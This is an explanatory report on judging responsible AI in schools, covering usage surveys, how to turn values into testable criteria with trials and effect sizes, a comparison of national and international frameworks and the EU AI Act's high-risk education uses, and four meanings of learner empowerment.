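# Responsible AI in education: how to judge whether a system empowers learners and supports teachers

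## AI in schools and what a criterion of success is

Artificial intelligence in education is software that does tasks traditionally thought to need human intelligence, for pupils, teachers or school managers. It may predict who will fail a course, suggest what to study next, or write a worksheet. Researchers have worked on such software for more than forty years, but it received little public attention until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone with a browser could then use generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code on request. Pupils could use it as easily as their teachers, and without asking the school.

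Governments, international bodies and companies have written many documents on what responsible AI in education would look like. Four aims recur in them: to empower learners, support teachers, share the benefits fairly, and sustain the use of AI at a cost that schools and societies can bear. Few people object to these aims, but it is harder to decide whether a particular product meets them. That decision requires a criterion, which is a stated condition that a system must meet to count as a success.

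### Three kinds of system

*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford University review by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, sorts AI tools by whether they reach students, educators, or the school as an organisation. "K–12" is the American term for all schooling up to about age 18.

A maths tutoring chatbot is a tool for learners. When a pupil types in an equation they cannot solve, such as 3x + 5 = 20, the chatbot asks what they could take away from both sides instead of giving the answer. Singapore's education ministry runs a similar tool, the Learning Assistant, on its national learning platform. It guides pupils with repeated questions, and teachers can limit the number of exchanges and read the conversations afterwards.

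The typical tool for teachers is a lesson planner. A teacher enters the topic, the age of the class, the length of the lesson and perhaps a note that four pupils are new to the language. The software returns a draft with timings, worked examples and a worksheet. The teacher then keeps, rewrites or discards the draft. Pupils don't use the planner themselves, but its examples and ordering of ideas may well reach them.

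A dropout predictor is a tool for the institution. Its developers fit a statistical model to the records of former pupils (attendance, marks and whether each one finished school) to estimate a pupil's probability of leaving early. The school runs the model on its current pupils and gives counsellors a list of those whose probability is above a cut-off. The list will include pupils who would have finished anyway and miss some who will leave. Lowering the cut-off reduces the misses but adds false alarms. Even a very accurate list helps a pupil only if a counsellor acts on it, so accuracy alone would be a poor criterion of success. Barnard and colleagues found that researchers have largely not evaluated institutional tools like this.

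### General-purpose chatbots and educational tools

AI in schools can be grouped by what it was built for as well as by who uses it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates general-purpose AI from AI built for education. In slides on its research, the OECD (2026) classes ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as general-purpose. It classes Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the non-profit Khan Academy, as educational, along with dropout predictors, although these are not generative.

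The distinction between educational AI tools and general-purpose chatbots is not always sharp. A developer can make an educational tool by adding instructions (give hints, never the full solution), curriculum material and teacher controls to a general language model, so both products may use the same model. How a tool is used also matters. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) credits better learning to tools "designed or used" with a teaching purpose. On that reading, a teacher who has pupils look for errors in a ChatGPT proof is using a general-purpose chatbot educationally, while a pupil who gets an AI tutor to hand over a finished answer is not. The distinction matters to the OECD because general-purpose chatbots can improve the work pupils hand in without improving what they learn.

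When pupils choose for themselves, they mostly pick general-purpose AI tools. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and media, found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 68% use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use AI tutors such as Khanmigo. A quarter of these users sometimes hand in an AI answer unchanged.

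### How many people use them

The usual American baseline is a set of surveys by RAND, a research organisation, from the 2024–25 school year. In these, 54% of middle and high school students (roughly ages 11 to 18) reported using AI for school, and 53% of English, maths and science teachers used it in their teaching. More than 16,000 people took part, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). The student figure had risen by more than 15 percentage points in a year and the teacher figure by more than 25.

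Pupils' use of AI has kept climbing. RAND's next report, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), covers May to December 2025. In that period, the share using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school, as K-12 Dive reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts use at four in five among high school and college students together. These figures are not directly comparable, because RAND asked about homework, Common Sense Media asked about schoolwork in or out of class, and the Stanford figure includes college students. Still, they all suggest that most older pupils use AI. School rules lag behind this use, as only half of American middle and high schools have an AI policy, according to the Stanford report, and 6% of teachers call the policies clear.

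American teachers' use of AI may have levelled off. In *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*, Ash reports that Gallup found six in ten using AI for work in 2024–25. In October 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put the share of educators who had used it in the previous year at 59%.

For other countries, the best source is the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which last questioned lower secondary teachers in 2024. About one in three had used AI in their work (the *Digital Education Outlook* gives 37%), but use varied widely between countries. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that around 75% of teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had used it, against fewer than 20% in France and Japan. Of the teachers who used AI, 64% generated lesson plans or activities with it,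 and only 25% used it to review data on pupils' participation or performance. TALIS's definition of AI includes speech recognition and data mining as well as chatbots. The figures are now two years old, so the average has probably changed.

### A school with a decision to make

An invented but ordinary secondary school has 900 pupils aged 11 to 16, with 180 pupils and six maths classes of 30 in each year group. A company offers it a maths chatbot for pupils and a planning assistant for teachers. The school can buy one, both or neither. The company promises in its brochure that pupils who use the chatbot get more of their homework right and that teachers who use the assistant save hours a week.

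The head teacher wants better exam results. Some of the maths staff fear that pupils will stop thinking, while others already make worksheets with ChatGPT and wonder why the school should pay for a chatbot. More than 40% of American teenagers have used AI for help with maths problems, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), and this school's pupils are probably not very different. So the school is choosing whether to add a maths chatbot to the ones its pupils already have.

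### From a value to a test

Suppose a school's staff agree that pupils should become more capable at mathematics. This value gives them a direction, but they cannot use it to judge whether a product has failed, because nobody has said what would count as failure.

To get a criterion, the school has to commit to a specific claim about what pupils will be able to do. It might write: "After a term with the chatbot, pupils can solve equations of a kind they have not met before, working alone, better than they would have done without it." "Working alone" excludes assisted performance, meaning how well pupils do while the AI is available. "Not met before" excludes memorised procedures, and "than they would have done without it" excludes the progress that pupils make in any term of teaching. The criterion is also much narrower than the value. It does not cover whether pupils enjoy maths or can tell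 when a chatbot is wrong, and a school that cares about those things needs further criteria.

An indicator is something the school can observe and take as a sign that the criterion is met. Here it could be pupils' marks on a closed-book paper of unfamiliar problems, which they sit three weeks after the school switches the chatbot off. The brochure uses a different indicator, the share of homework that pupils get right. This is a proxy, an easily collected indicator used in place of what matters. It is a poor proxy here, because a chatbot that simply supplied the answers would push it close to 100%.

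Asking pupils is also easy, but their answers are hard to interpret. In the Common Sense Media survey, 66% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork agreed that it helps them understand the work and not just finish it faster, while 39% felt that they miss out on learning when they use it to complete assignments. Some must have agreed with both statements, and they may be right about both, but a teacher can't learn from either answer what a pupil can do without AI.

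The last part of a criterion is a test that the product could fail. The school gives the chatbot to three randomly chosen classes out of the six in a year group, sets all six the same exam, and compares the average marks. Before the test starts, the school writes down how large a gap would justify the price. If it waits until the marks are in, people who already wanted the chatbot are likely to decide that the gap is large enough.

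Laying out these steps shows where people disagree. A governor who doubts that pupils should still learn to solve equations by hand disputes the value, and no exam result will change his mind. A teacher who thinks a three-week delay is too short accepts the value and the criterion but wants a better indicator. Much writing on AI ethics discusses only values. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) notes "a paucity of guidelines" on how to put general principles into practice in specific designs.

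The planning assistant needs its own chain. Its criterion could be that teachers spend less time on routine preparation, that their lessons get no worse, and that the time saved goes to pupils. Barnard and colleagues argue that the worth of such tools probably depends on that last condition. One indicator for it comes from Gallup's October 2026 poll, in which 64% of the educators who use AI said it had freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. This figure reflects educators' own impressions, so a school would also want to see timetables and lesson plans.

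### Why use AI, and how

The US National Science Foundation funded a committee under Xiaoming Zhai and Kent Crippen to work out principles for AI in science education. *Charting the Future of AI-supported Science Education* (2026) lists the committee's eight headings, from fairness and privacy to accountability. *The Landscape of AI in Science Education* (Zhai and Crippen, 2026) divides such principles into ethical and responsible ones. Ethical principles concern why anyone should use AI at all, meaning the purposes and human aims that justify it. Responsible principles concern how to use it, which covers safeguards, practices and methods.

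The school could have a good answer to how the chatbot is used but not to why, or the reverse. Suppose the company encrypts every conversation, lets teachers read and correct what the chatbot tells pupils, and checks its algebra every month. That would answer most questions about how. But if the school bought the chatbot only because the neighbouring school had one, it would still not have answered why. It is at least as likely that a school with an excellent reason, such as evening help for pupils who have nobody at home to ask, buys a chatbot that makes mistakes with fractions.

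The division is useful, though some principles fall on both sides of it. Fairness can be a reason for using AI (more pupils get to do real science) and also a safeguard on its use (somebody checks whether automated marking underrates pupils from certain language backgrounds). Everyday policy language also blurs the distinction, since "responsible AI" usually covers both why and how AI is used. A school needs criteria of both sorts, because it can have a complete list of safeguards without checking whether pupils learn more.

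### Reading a trial

The standard way to test whether a tool causes pupils to learn more is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign pupils, classes or schools either to a group that gets the tool or to a control group that does not. The control group shows what would have happened without the tool. Assignment is random because volunteers differ from everyone else. If the keenest teachers adopted a chatbot first, their classes might do better with or without it. Random assignment spreads keen teachers across both groups, so any remaining difference is due to either the tool or chance.

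Trials use different exams with different marks, so researchers convert results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of pupils fall within one SD of the average. The effect size is then

$$d = \frac{\text{average of the group with the tool} - \text{average of the control group}}{\text{SD of the scores}}$$

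Suppose the control classes average 60 marks, with a standard deviation (SD) of 15. If the chatbot classes average 61.5, the effect is 0.1 SD; if they average 64.5, it is 0.3 SD. A pupil who would have been at the 50th percentile rises to about the 54th with an effect of 0.1 SD and to about the 62nd with 0.3 SD. Pupils near the top or bottom move fewer percentile points, so one at the 10th percentile would reach about the 12th or the 16th.

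Chance is harder to rule out. With 90 pupils in each group, the most that one year group allows, the margin of error is about 0.29 SD in either direction, too wide to reliably detect a true effect of 0.1 SD. A trial needs nearly 1,600 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and about 175 for an effect of 0.3 SD. These figures assume that pupils' results are independent. Classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so assigning whole classes at random raises the numbers needed, while adjusting for each pupil's earlier marks lowers them. The school could probably detect a large benefit or harm by itself. To detect smaller effects, it would have to join with other schools or rely on trials done elsewhere.

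Barnard and colleagues cite a review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools that found only 20 with strong causal evidence, either from random assignment or from quasi-experiments (careful comparisons without random assignment). None of the 20 tested a pupil-facing tool in an American school. Many of the studies also measured pupils while the AI was still available or shortly afterwards, so a reported effect of 0.3 SD may reflect assisted performance and be weak evidence of unassisted performance, which is the school's criterion. Products also change fast enough that the version tested may no longer be on sale.

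The control classes in the school's own trial would not have the new maths chatbot, but they would still have access to other AI. In the Common Sense Media survey, 59% of the American teenagers who had run into a block on an AI tool at school had used their own device instead. The trial would therefore measure what the chatbot adds for pupils who can open ChatGPT at home. That is the right comparison for a head teacher deciding whether to pay for the chatbot, though a researcher who wanted to know the effect of AI as such would consider the control pupils' use of AI contamination.

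## What the main frameworks ask for

The school with the maths chatbot can draw on existing criteria. Since 2021, a British institute, the European Commission, England's Department for Education, UNESCO and the OECD have published documents on what schools should expect of AI. The documents differ in who has to act on them, and most have no consequences for anyone who ignores them. The exception is the EU's AI Act, which is a law, but it singles out only four uses of AI in education, and the duties for those uses do not start until December 2027.

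### A checklist for buyers

Anthony Seldon, Priya Lakhani and Rose Luckin launched the Institute for Ethical AI in Education in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education*, a web page on the project's history, lists the funders as Microsoft, the publishers Pearson and McGraw Hill, the private school group Nord Anglia Education, and a charitable foundation. Some of these companies sell to schools, which matters because the framework is a guide for buyers. The Institute interviewed experts, held eight roundtables (three of them for young people), published its framework in 2021 and then closed as planned.

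The Institute for Ethical AI in Education's *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education* has nine objectives, split into 33 criteria, each with a checklist question. The Institute wrote it for the people who choose and buy AI for schools, because they ultimately decide which products pupils use. The Institute reasoned that suppliers would have to design better products if buyers turned away those who could not answer the questions.

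Each of the Institute's criteria is an action for the buyer, not a condition that the product must meet. On educational goals, for example, the buyer names the goal, states the expected impact and how to measure it, asks the supplier for evidence, and later checks whether the product achieved it. If it didn't, the buyer works out whether the fault lies in the product's design or in how the school used it. A school must not penalise a pupil for a predicted dropout, and should act to prevent it instead. Before buying, a school must also assess whether the AI could undermine or marginalise its teachers. None of the 33 criteria concerns price or environmental impact. The framework has no legal force, and the Institute states in a disclaimer that it is not advice and may not be fit for purpose.

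Khan Academy, the non-profit behind the Khanmigo tutor, later adopted the nine objectives with small edits. Its staff liked the list but found that the objectives "don't tell us what we should do about them" as developers, so they combined it with a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under each objective the staff wrote "guardrails", which are narrower statements about the product. For each guardrail they list what could go wrong, rate the likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, and work on the risks rated high on both.

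One guardrail is to have mechanisms that prevent non-educational uses. Before launching Khanmigo in 2023, Khan Academy staff rated the risk of harmful use as high. They had never run such a tutor, so they based the rating on what they had seen in their own discussion forums. They then added software to screen messages, automatic emails to an adult linked to the child's account, transcripts that parents and teachers can read, and testers who try to break the system. They guessed that these measures would lower the risk to medium, and they report that this happened.

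### Questions for teachers

The European Commission published guidelines for teachers in 2022 and revised them after generative AI spread. The revised version, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026), is non-binding and mainly for teachers and school leaders. It rests on five considerations. Human dignity means treating people as valuable in themselves and not as data objects, and includes privacy and autonomy. Fairness covers equal access to opportunity and non-discrimination. Trustworthiness means that a tool is reliable, is transparent about how it works and avoids bias. Academic integrity covers honest use and assessments that stay valid when pupils have AI. Justified choice means making decisions collectively and giving reasons for them.

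The practical part of the guidelines is eight sets of questions, with one column for teachers and one for schools. The sets cover oversight, transparency, inclusion, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, privacy, technical safety and accountability. Teachers ask, "Can I detect if the AI has made a mistake?", while schools ask who is responsible for checking the output. Teachers also ask whether they have information about the tool's environmental impact, a topic few other frameworks cover.

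The Commission illustrates its questions with eleven scenarios, one of which is similar to the school's planning assistant. In it, a school introduces a tool that writes worksheets and quizzes from approved textbooks, aiming to cut planning time and improve factual accuracy. The Commission highlights five questions, on reviewing the output, understanding it, spotting mistakes, testing for bias and dividing responsibilities. None of them is about whether the tool cut planning time. Elsewhere the Commission advises schools to run a pilot first, with specific criteria for learning outcomes, value for money and ethical use, but it leaves schools to write those criteria.

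### Rules for suppliers

England's approach is different because it is aimed at companies. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets product safety standards for developers and suppliers, and schools may use them when choosing a product. The standards are guidance, not law, but the Department lists binding laws on data protection, equality and online safety beside most of them. The nine headings published in January 2025 cover a product's purpose, its intended uses, the filtering of harmful content, the monitoring of pupils, security, personal data, copyright, testing and governance. The Department added four more on 19 January 2026, covering pupils' thinking skills, their emotional and social development, their mental health, and manipulation.

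The January 2026 additions are the most specific demands in any of these documents. For example, a learner-facing product should not give full solutions by default and should log how often pupils ask it to do the thinking for them. Developers should also publish a child-development impact plan with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals. The brochure for the maths chatbot would conflict with an older, simpler rule that suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools do and should back any claim with robust and transparent evidence.

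The Department's standards have no heading for teachers' workload, equity or the environment. They do list equality law among the regulations they could help a school comply with, and the Department asks for testing with a diverse range of users. It directly addresses staff burden only once, when it asks that reports on pupils' attempts to reach prohibited content not add "too much burden" on supervisors. But the standards also call for reports on every learner's usage, engagement and offloading. A maths teacher with five classes of 30 would have reports on 150 pupils to look at, and the standards don't require anyone to show that she has time to do so.

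The planning assistant faces light requirements. Apart from the two opening headings, which apply to every product, the Department marks six as relevant to teacher-facing tools: security, privacy, intellectual property, design and testing, governance, and manipulation. A planner could satisfy all six without saving teachers any time. Schools also seem dissatisfied with the guidance. In September 2026, witnesses told the House of Commons Education Committee that schools are "desperate" for clearer guidance, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026).

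### Advice to governments

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, writes mainly for governments. In 2023 it published the first global guidance on generative AI in education. *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, a summary by the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, describes UNESCO's recommendations to policymakers and institutions for regulating these tools to protect human agency, inclusion, gender equality and linguistic diversity. Media and Learning's *UNESCO urges swift regulation of generative AI in schools* highlights the recommendations on teacher training and a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class. In 2024 UNESCO added two competency frameworks, one for students and one for teachers. These set standards for what people should know about AI and be able to do with it, not for AI products.

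Governments have since been adapting the teacher framework. Egypt launched a national version, developed with UNESCO, in July 2026. *Egypt Launches Nationally Contextualized AI Competency Framework for Teachers Under UNESCO Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as among the first in the world. A UNESCO institute and Shanghai Open University compared 38 AI competency frameworks for teachers from around the world, according to *助力教师AI能力建设和智能教育工具构建，多项成果集中发布* (江庆龄, 2026), a news report from China. They advised teaching AI skills together with lesson design, and starting with small pilots, evaluating the effect on teaching and only then expanding.

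UNESCO's most recent statement is a declaration that ministers and representatives of 23 countries adopted in September 2026. It contains eight priority actions, which 穆灿灿 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, sets out in full. Three of them go further than the other frameworks. The ministers want teacher training to be a precondition for developing and using AI. They aim to assess the full cost of a system before adopting it, including connections, hardware, local adaptation, exchange-rate risk, training and switching to another system later. They also promise to build their own capacity to evaluate and monitor systems and to stop using them when necessary. However, the declaration is a political promise that courts will not enforce.

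The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* is a research report with recommendations. Its advice on learners is mostly that they should develop independent thinking and foundational skills first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose chatbots. The OECD also wants governments to fund tools that teachers and learners help to design, to research whether they work, and to provide the devices, connections and training without which some pupils would miss out. In its survey, 72% of lower secondary teachers believed that AI can harm academic integrity by letting students pass off others' work as their own, and 57% agreed that it helps with lesson plans.

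Among researchers' proposals, the American science education committee under Zhai and Crippen offers only principles. Shanghai Open University comes closer to measurement with two evaluation guides, released alongside the comparison of 38 frameworks. According to 江庆龄, evaluators using one guide judge an AI agent used in teaching by students' engagement, mastery of knowledge and higher-order thinking. The other guide uses large AI models to assess learners' behaviour, cognition and emotions from several kinds of data. A school in the EU would have to be careful with it, because the AI Act largely bans inferring emotions in education.

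### What they share and what they leave out

| Framework | Addressee | Learners | Teachers | Equity | Sustainability | Does it supply a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Ethical AI in Education (2021) | Buyers in schools | More control over their own learning | Training; no loss of authority; better processes | Bias checks, access, additional needs | Nothing on money or environment | Buyer must set and monitor a goal; no threshold |
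| Khan Academy | Its own developers | As the Institute | Efficiency that preserves human relationships | Non-discrimination | No objective | Internal risk ratings |
| European Commission guidelines (2026) | Teachers and school leaders | Critical thinking, integrity, wellbeing | Oversight and training; no question on time saved | Two of the eight sets of questions | Environmental questions; value for money in pilots | Questions; a "no" need not stop the tool |
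| Department for Education (2026) | Developers and suppliers | Detailed rules on answers, dependence and safety | Some controls and reports; no heading for workload | No heading; equality law and diverse testing | No heading | Many rules a product can fail; no threshold for learning |
| UNESCO ministers' declaration (2026) | Governments | Critical use; suited to age | Training as a precondition | Multilingual and inclusive design | Full cost, including exit | Promise to evaluate, monitor and stop |
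| OECD (2026) | Governments | Skills without AI first | A part in designing the tools | Devices, connections, training | Nothing on environment in its main recommendations | Calls for research on effectiveness |

All the frameworks in the table call for a person to remain in charge and for learners' data to be protected, and nearly all call for teachers who understand the tools. This agreement is unsurprising because most of the wording is so general.

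None of the six frameworks sets a figure for how much pupils should improve, with or without the AI. The school's criterion from the previous section, about solving unfamiliar equations alone after a term, is stricter than anything in the table. The frameworks are also weak on teachers' working time. The Institute has an objective on administration and workload, but its criteria cover only whether "processes" improve, and a process can improve for the office without shortening staff hours. This may be why the unions have started writing their own material. In November 2026 the European Trade Union Committee for Education launched an AI handbook for its member unions, with workload, professional autonomy and working conditions as central concerns (ETUCE, 2026).

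Some omissions from the English standards are to be expected because the standards are written for suppliers, who can do little about, for example, a school's timetable. This doesn't explain the omission on equity. A supplier can test whether its chatbot explains fractions as well to a pupil who writes in halting English as to one who writes fluently, and the Department could have asked for the result.

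### Four uses that EU law treats as high-risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. A few practices are illegal. Others are "high-risk", which means that they are legal but carry strict duties. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk areas, and under education it has four uses:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning;
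- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter;
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour.

This is because such decisions can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define "institution" broadly, to include public and private bodies at every level from early childhood to adult education, online or in person, as well as non-formal courses. An app that someone chooses to use at home, with no certificate at the end, is not covered.

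The provider, usually the company that makes the system, has most of the duties. It must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, document how the system works, give the school clear information, and design the system to be accurate, secure and subject to human oversight. A school that uses a high-risk system also has duties, including assessing the system's impact on people's fundamental rights.

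A system can fall within one of the four uses and still not count as high-risk if it does not materially influence the decision. The Act lists four exceptions. The system may do a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given. It may improve work a person has finished, for example by checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as a marker suddenly becoming harsher, if a person reviews what it finds. Or it may do only preparatory work, such as translating and indexing application documents. A provider who relies on an exception must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

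A system cannot be exempted from high-risk status if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. Software that allocates children to state schools by home address, siblings and parental status is therefore always high-risk, even if the task seems routine.

Assuming the school is in the EU, the European Commission's published examples help classify its two products. The planning assistant does not evaluate pupils, so it is outside the four uses. The maths chatbot's classification depends on how its output is used. If it comments on a pupil's working and the teacher never uses those comments for grades, the nearest example is a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses, which is not high-risk. If it writes a report with grades after each unit and the teacher consults the reports when deciding the final mark, it matches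 an example that the Commission treats as high-risk. A chatbot that tests pupils and picks their next exercises from the results is harder to classify, because the Act's wording includes outcomes that "steer the learning process". The Commission treats a learning companion for dyslexic and autistic students as not high-risk even though it adapts their materials, apparently because its makers do not intend it to assess students.

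None of the four uses mentions dropout prediction. A school that used its predictor's list to move pupils into a different programme would probably be assigning them under the first use, while a counsellor who used the list only to decide whom to talk to probably would not. The Commission's guidelines for educators could easily mislead teachers, because they describe behavioural monitoring and progress tracking in general as high-risk, while the draft is narrower. Cameras that look for bullying in corridors are outside the education list, although they may be high-risk under another heading if they identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

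Some of the lines the European Commission draws look too generous. Suppose a person supervising an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission puts this under the exception for improving a finished human activity. But the suspicion is not a finished decision, and a report that appears to confirm it could well decide the outcome. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the Commission's guidelines are non-binding even in final form and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

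The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The Commission's guidelines for educators still give the earlier date because they were completed in November 2025. One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. So as of December 2026, a school in the EU can buy an AI marking system whose maker is not yet under any of the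 high-risk duties, although the ban on inferring emotions is already in force.

### Are the principles too vague to rule anything out?

Critics of these documents doubt that they constrain anybody. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, complains of a "dizzying number of indexes, frameworks and indicators", and its *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026) raises in its title the harsher suspicion that the frameworks help AI companies get into schools. The underlying objection is that a principle every product satisfies cannot be used to judge products.

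The worst version of the maths chatbot, which simply gives pupils the answers, illustrates the complaint. Its maker could sign up to the Institute's objective that AI should increase learners' control over their learning, since pupils decide when to ask and what to ask about. It could also sign up to the objective on educational goals by counting more correct homework as a goal. A school could answer "no" to several of the Commission's questions about the chatbot and still buy it, since the Commission states that a "no" does not necessarily rule out a tool.

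A principle cannot decide a case alone, but it can oblige a supplier to produce evidence, which the supplier may not have. One of the Institute's 2021 criteria is that measures of student performance should align with recognised tests or rest on evidence. The share of homework that pupils get right while a chatbot is helping them would be hard to justify under that criterion, so a school that applied it seriously could reject a sales pitch based on that figure. Principles also become more specific as people apply them. Khan Academy turned "achieving educational goals" into guardrails and then into features that a parent can see, and England's Department for Education now has rules that a chatbot would clearly break by giving pupils the answers.

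Defenders of the principle can add that precise rules have drawbacks too. By default, an English product should not show complete worked examples, yet studying them is an ordinary way to learn algebra, and a teacher might want a chatbot that offers them. The Department allows exceptions in specific cases, but somebody has to decide which cases deserve one. To do that, they need to go back to the rule's purpose, which is to protect pupils' thinking, and an empty principle could not guide that decision.

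This reply is convincing about what principles can do, but less so about what has happened to most of them. The example Khan Academy chose to publish is listed under the objective on educational goals, but it deals with the risk of children typing inappropriate things, and its measures are moderation measures. A pupil who uses the tutor politely and learns nothing would not trigger any of them. The company also wrote the guardrails, rated the risks and judged the results itself. Another guardrail does call for a plan to monitor the expected impact, but it is easier to make such a plan than to achieve the impact.

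So the objection holds for the Commission's questions, which bring the decision no closer, but not for the English rules on what a product may show a pupil. The Institute's checklist falls in between, because it excludes a product only if the buyer is willing to reject it. Citing a framework therefore settles very little for the head teacher. She would have to pick the few demands that a product could fail, write down what counts as failing, and add the demands that nobody has written for her, starting with what pupils can do by themselves.

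## What it means to empower a learner

Writers on AI in education use "empower" to mean at least four different things. A 13-year-old at the school with the maths chatbot might hand in better homework because the chatbot helped with it. She might learn to solve equations alone that she couldn't solve before. She might get more say over what she practises and how. Or she might simply feel that she is better at maths. A product can bring about any one of these without the others, so a school that wants empowered pupils has to decide which of them it wants.

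### Four meanings of empowerment

The distinction between better work and greater ability predates chatbots. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), the psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology are what people achieve while using it, and effects of it are the changes that remain when they work without it, which roughly correspond to assisted and unassisted performance. Effects with a technology still matter. If a pupil uses a chatbot to write a clear letter to her mother's landlord, the family has a clear letter, although she may be no better at writing letters.

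Having more say is a separate matter, which Perkins (1993) later analysed in *Person-plus*. He uses "executive function" for the work of making choices, such as which problem to tackle and what to do next. Teachers, textbooks and software all take over some of this work. Perkins generally accepts this, since following good instructions is often best, and a child practising her spelling may never need control of the drill. But he worries that pupils rarely get control back. Schools choose nearly all the problems. After pupils leave, nobody sets problems for them, and their teachers wonder why they can't see where their maths applies. A chatbot that always picks the next exercise could likewise make a pupil quick at equations but leave her not knowing what she needs to practise.

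Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator, wanted learners to have far more say than a choice of three difficulty levels gives them. He criticized what he called the banking model, in which teachers deposit information in passive students, and proposed teaching through dialogue about problems that learners could act on. Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, apply his ideas to teacher training. They want teachers to help students question AI systems and the power behind them, as well as use them. They see holding back from AI or refusing it, as well as adopting it, as ways for people to exercise agency.

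In self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people are better motivated when they experience autonomy (having a say), competence and relatedness (a connection to other people). Teachers can support autonomy without leaving pupils to themselves. Barnard Gonzalez, Agnew and Loeb (2026), in *The Learning Experiences that Matter and AI's Role*, describe such teachers as acknowledging pupils' feelings, explaining why a task is worth doing, offering limited choices and avoiding controlling language. But the theory is about motivation, and by "competence" it means feeling effective, which a pupil can do while a chatbot does most of the work.

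The Learner Empowerment Scale, a questionnaire that Frymier, Shulman and Houser published in 1996, has the same limit. They borrowed the concept from research on employees and defined empowerment as a form of intrinsic motivation. *Students' Perceptions of Learner Empowerment and Involvement* (Jernberg, 2008) includes an adapted version with 35 statements that students rate from 1 to 7. Nine of the statements concern competence, such as "I would feel very competent in this class", and students rate them without performing any task. Four others are about whether the class would be exciting, boring, interesting or something to look forward to, which sounds more like satisfaction.

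Jernberg gave this questionnaire to 264 college students after each had read one of eight descriptions of the first day of a course. The descriptions varied in the instructor's manner and in how much technology the instructor used, from none to a fully online course. Students who read about a relaxed instructor who smiled and made eye contact expected to feel more empowered, while the amount of technology made no significant difference. The finding is useful for understanding how instructors affect students' expectations, but the study did not measure learning, because the students had only read about a course.

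Learners' feelings are also a poor guide to how much control they have. Perkins cites research by Mark Lepper and colleagues on expert tutors, who leave pupils feeling empowered while quietly controlling much of their path through the questions. A company could design a chatbot to do the same.

Engagement, satisfaction and access are easier to measure than any of the four meanings of empowerment, so people often measure those instead. Engagement is the time and attention a pupil gives a chatbot. She may give it a lot of both because it is teaching her something, or because she has come to rely on it for company, which is a separate problem. Satisfaction is whether she liked it, and access is whether she can use it at all.

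The economist Amartya Sen's idea of capability gives a clear reason to separate access from empowerment. Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and in *Human Rights and Capabilities* he explains it as a person's opportunity to do and be things that are valuable. Money, books and software are only means to this. Hart and Brando (2018), in *A capability approach to children's well-being, agency and participatory rights in education*, give the example of reading. To be free to read, a child needs the skill, books in a language she understands, and a society whose laws protect her reading. Hart and Brando call these preconditions conversion factors. A learner with a chatbot licence also needs conversion factors, including enough mathematical vocabulary to ask a question and enough knowledge to notice a bad answer.

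Evaluators can easily confuse task success, satisfaction, learning and autonomy. *Rethinking AI Evaluation through TEACH-AI* (Ding and Magerko, 2025) lists indicators for judging AI assistants in education. Its indicators of helpfulness include task success and user ratings. Those for learning exploration include performance on transfer tasks, where learners apply what they know to something new, and measures of autonomy and competence from self-determination theory. These are all worth collecting, but Ding and Magerko also plan an overall index, and in such an index a pupil's enjoyment could make up for her learning nothing.

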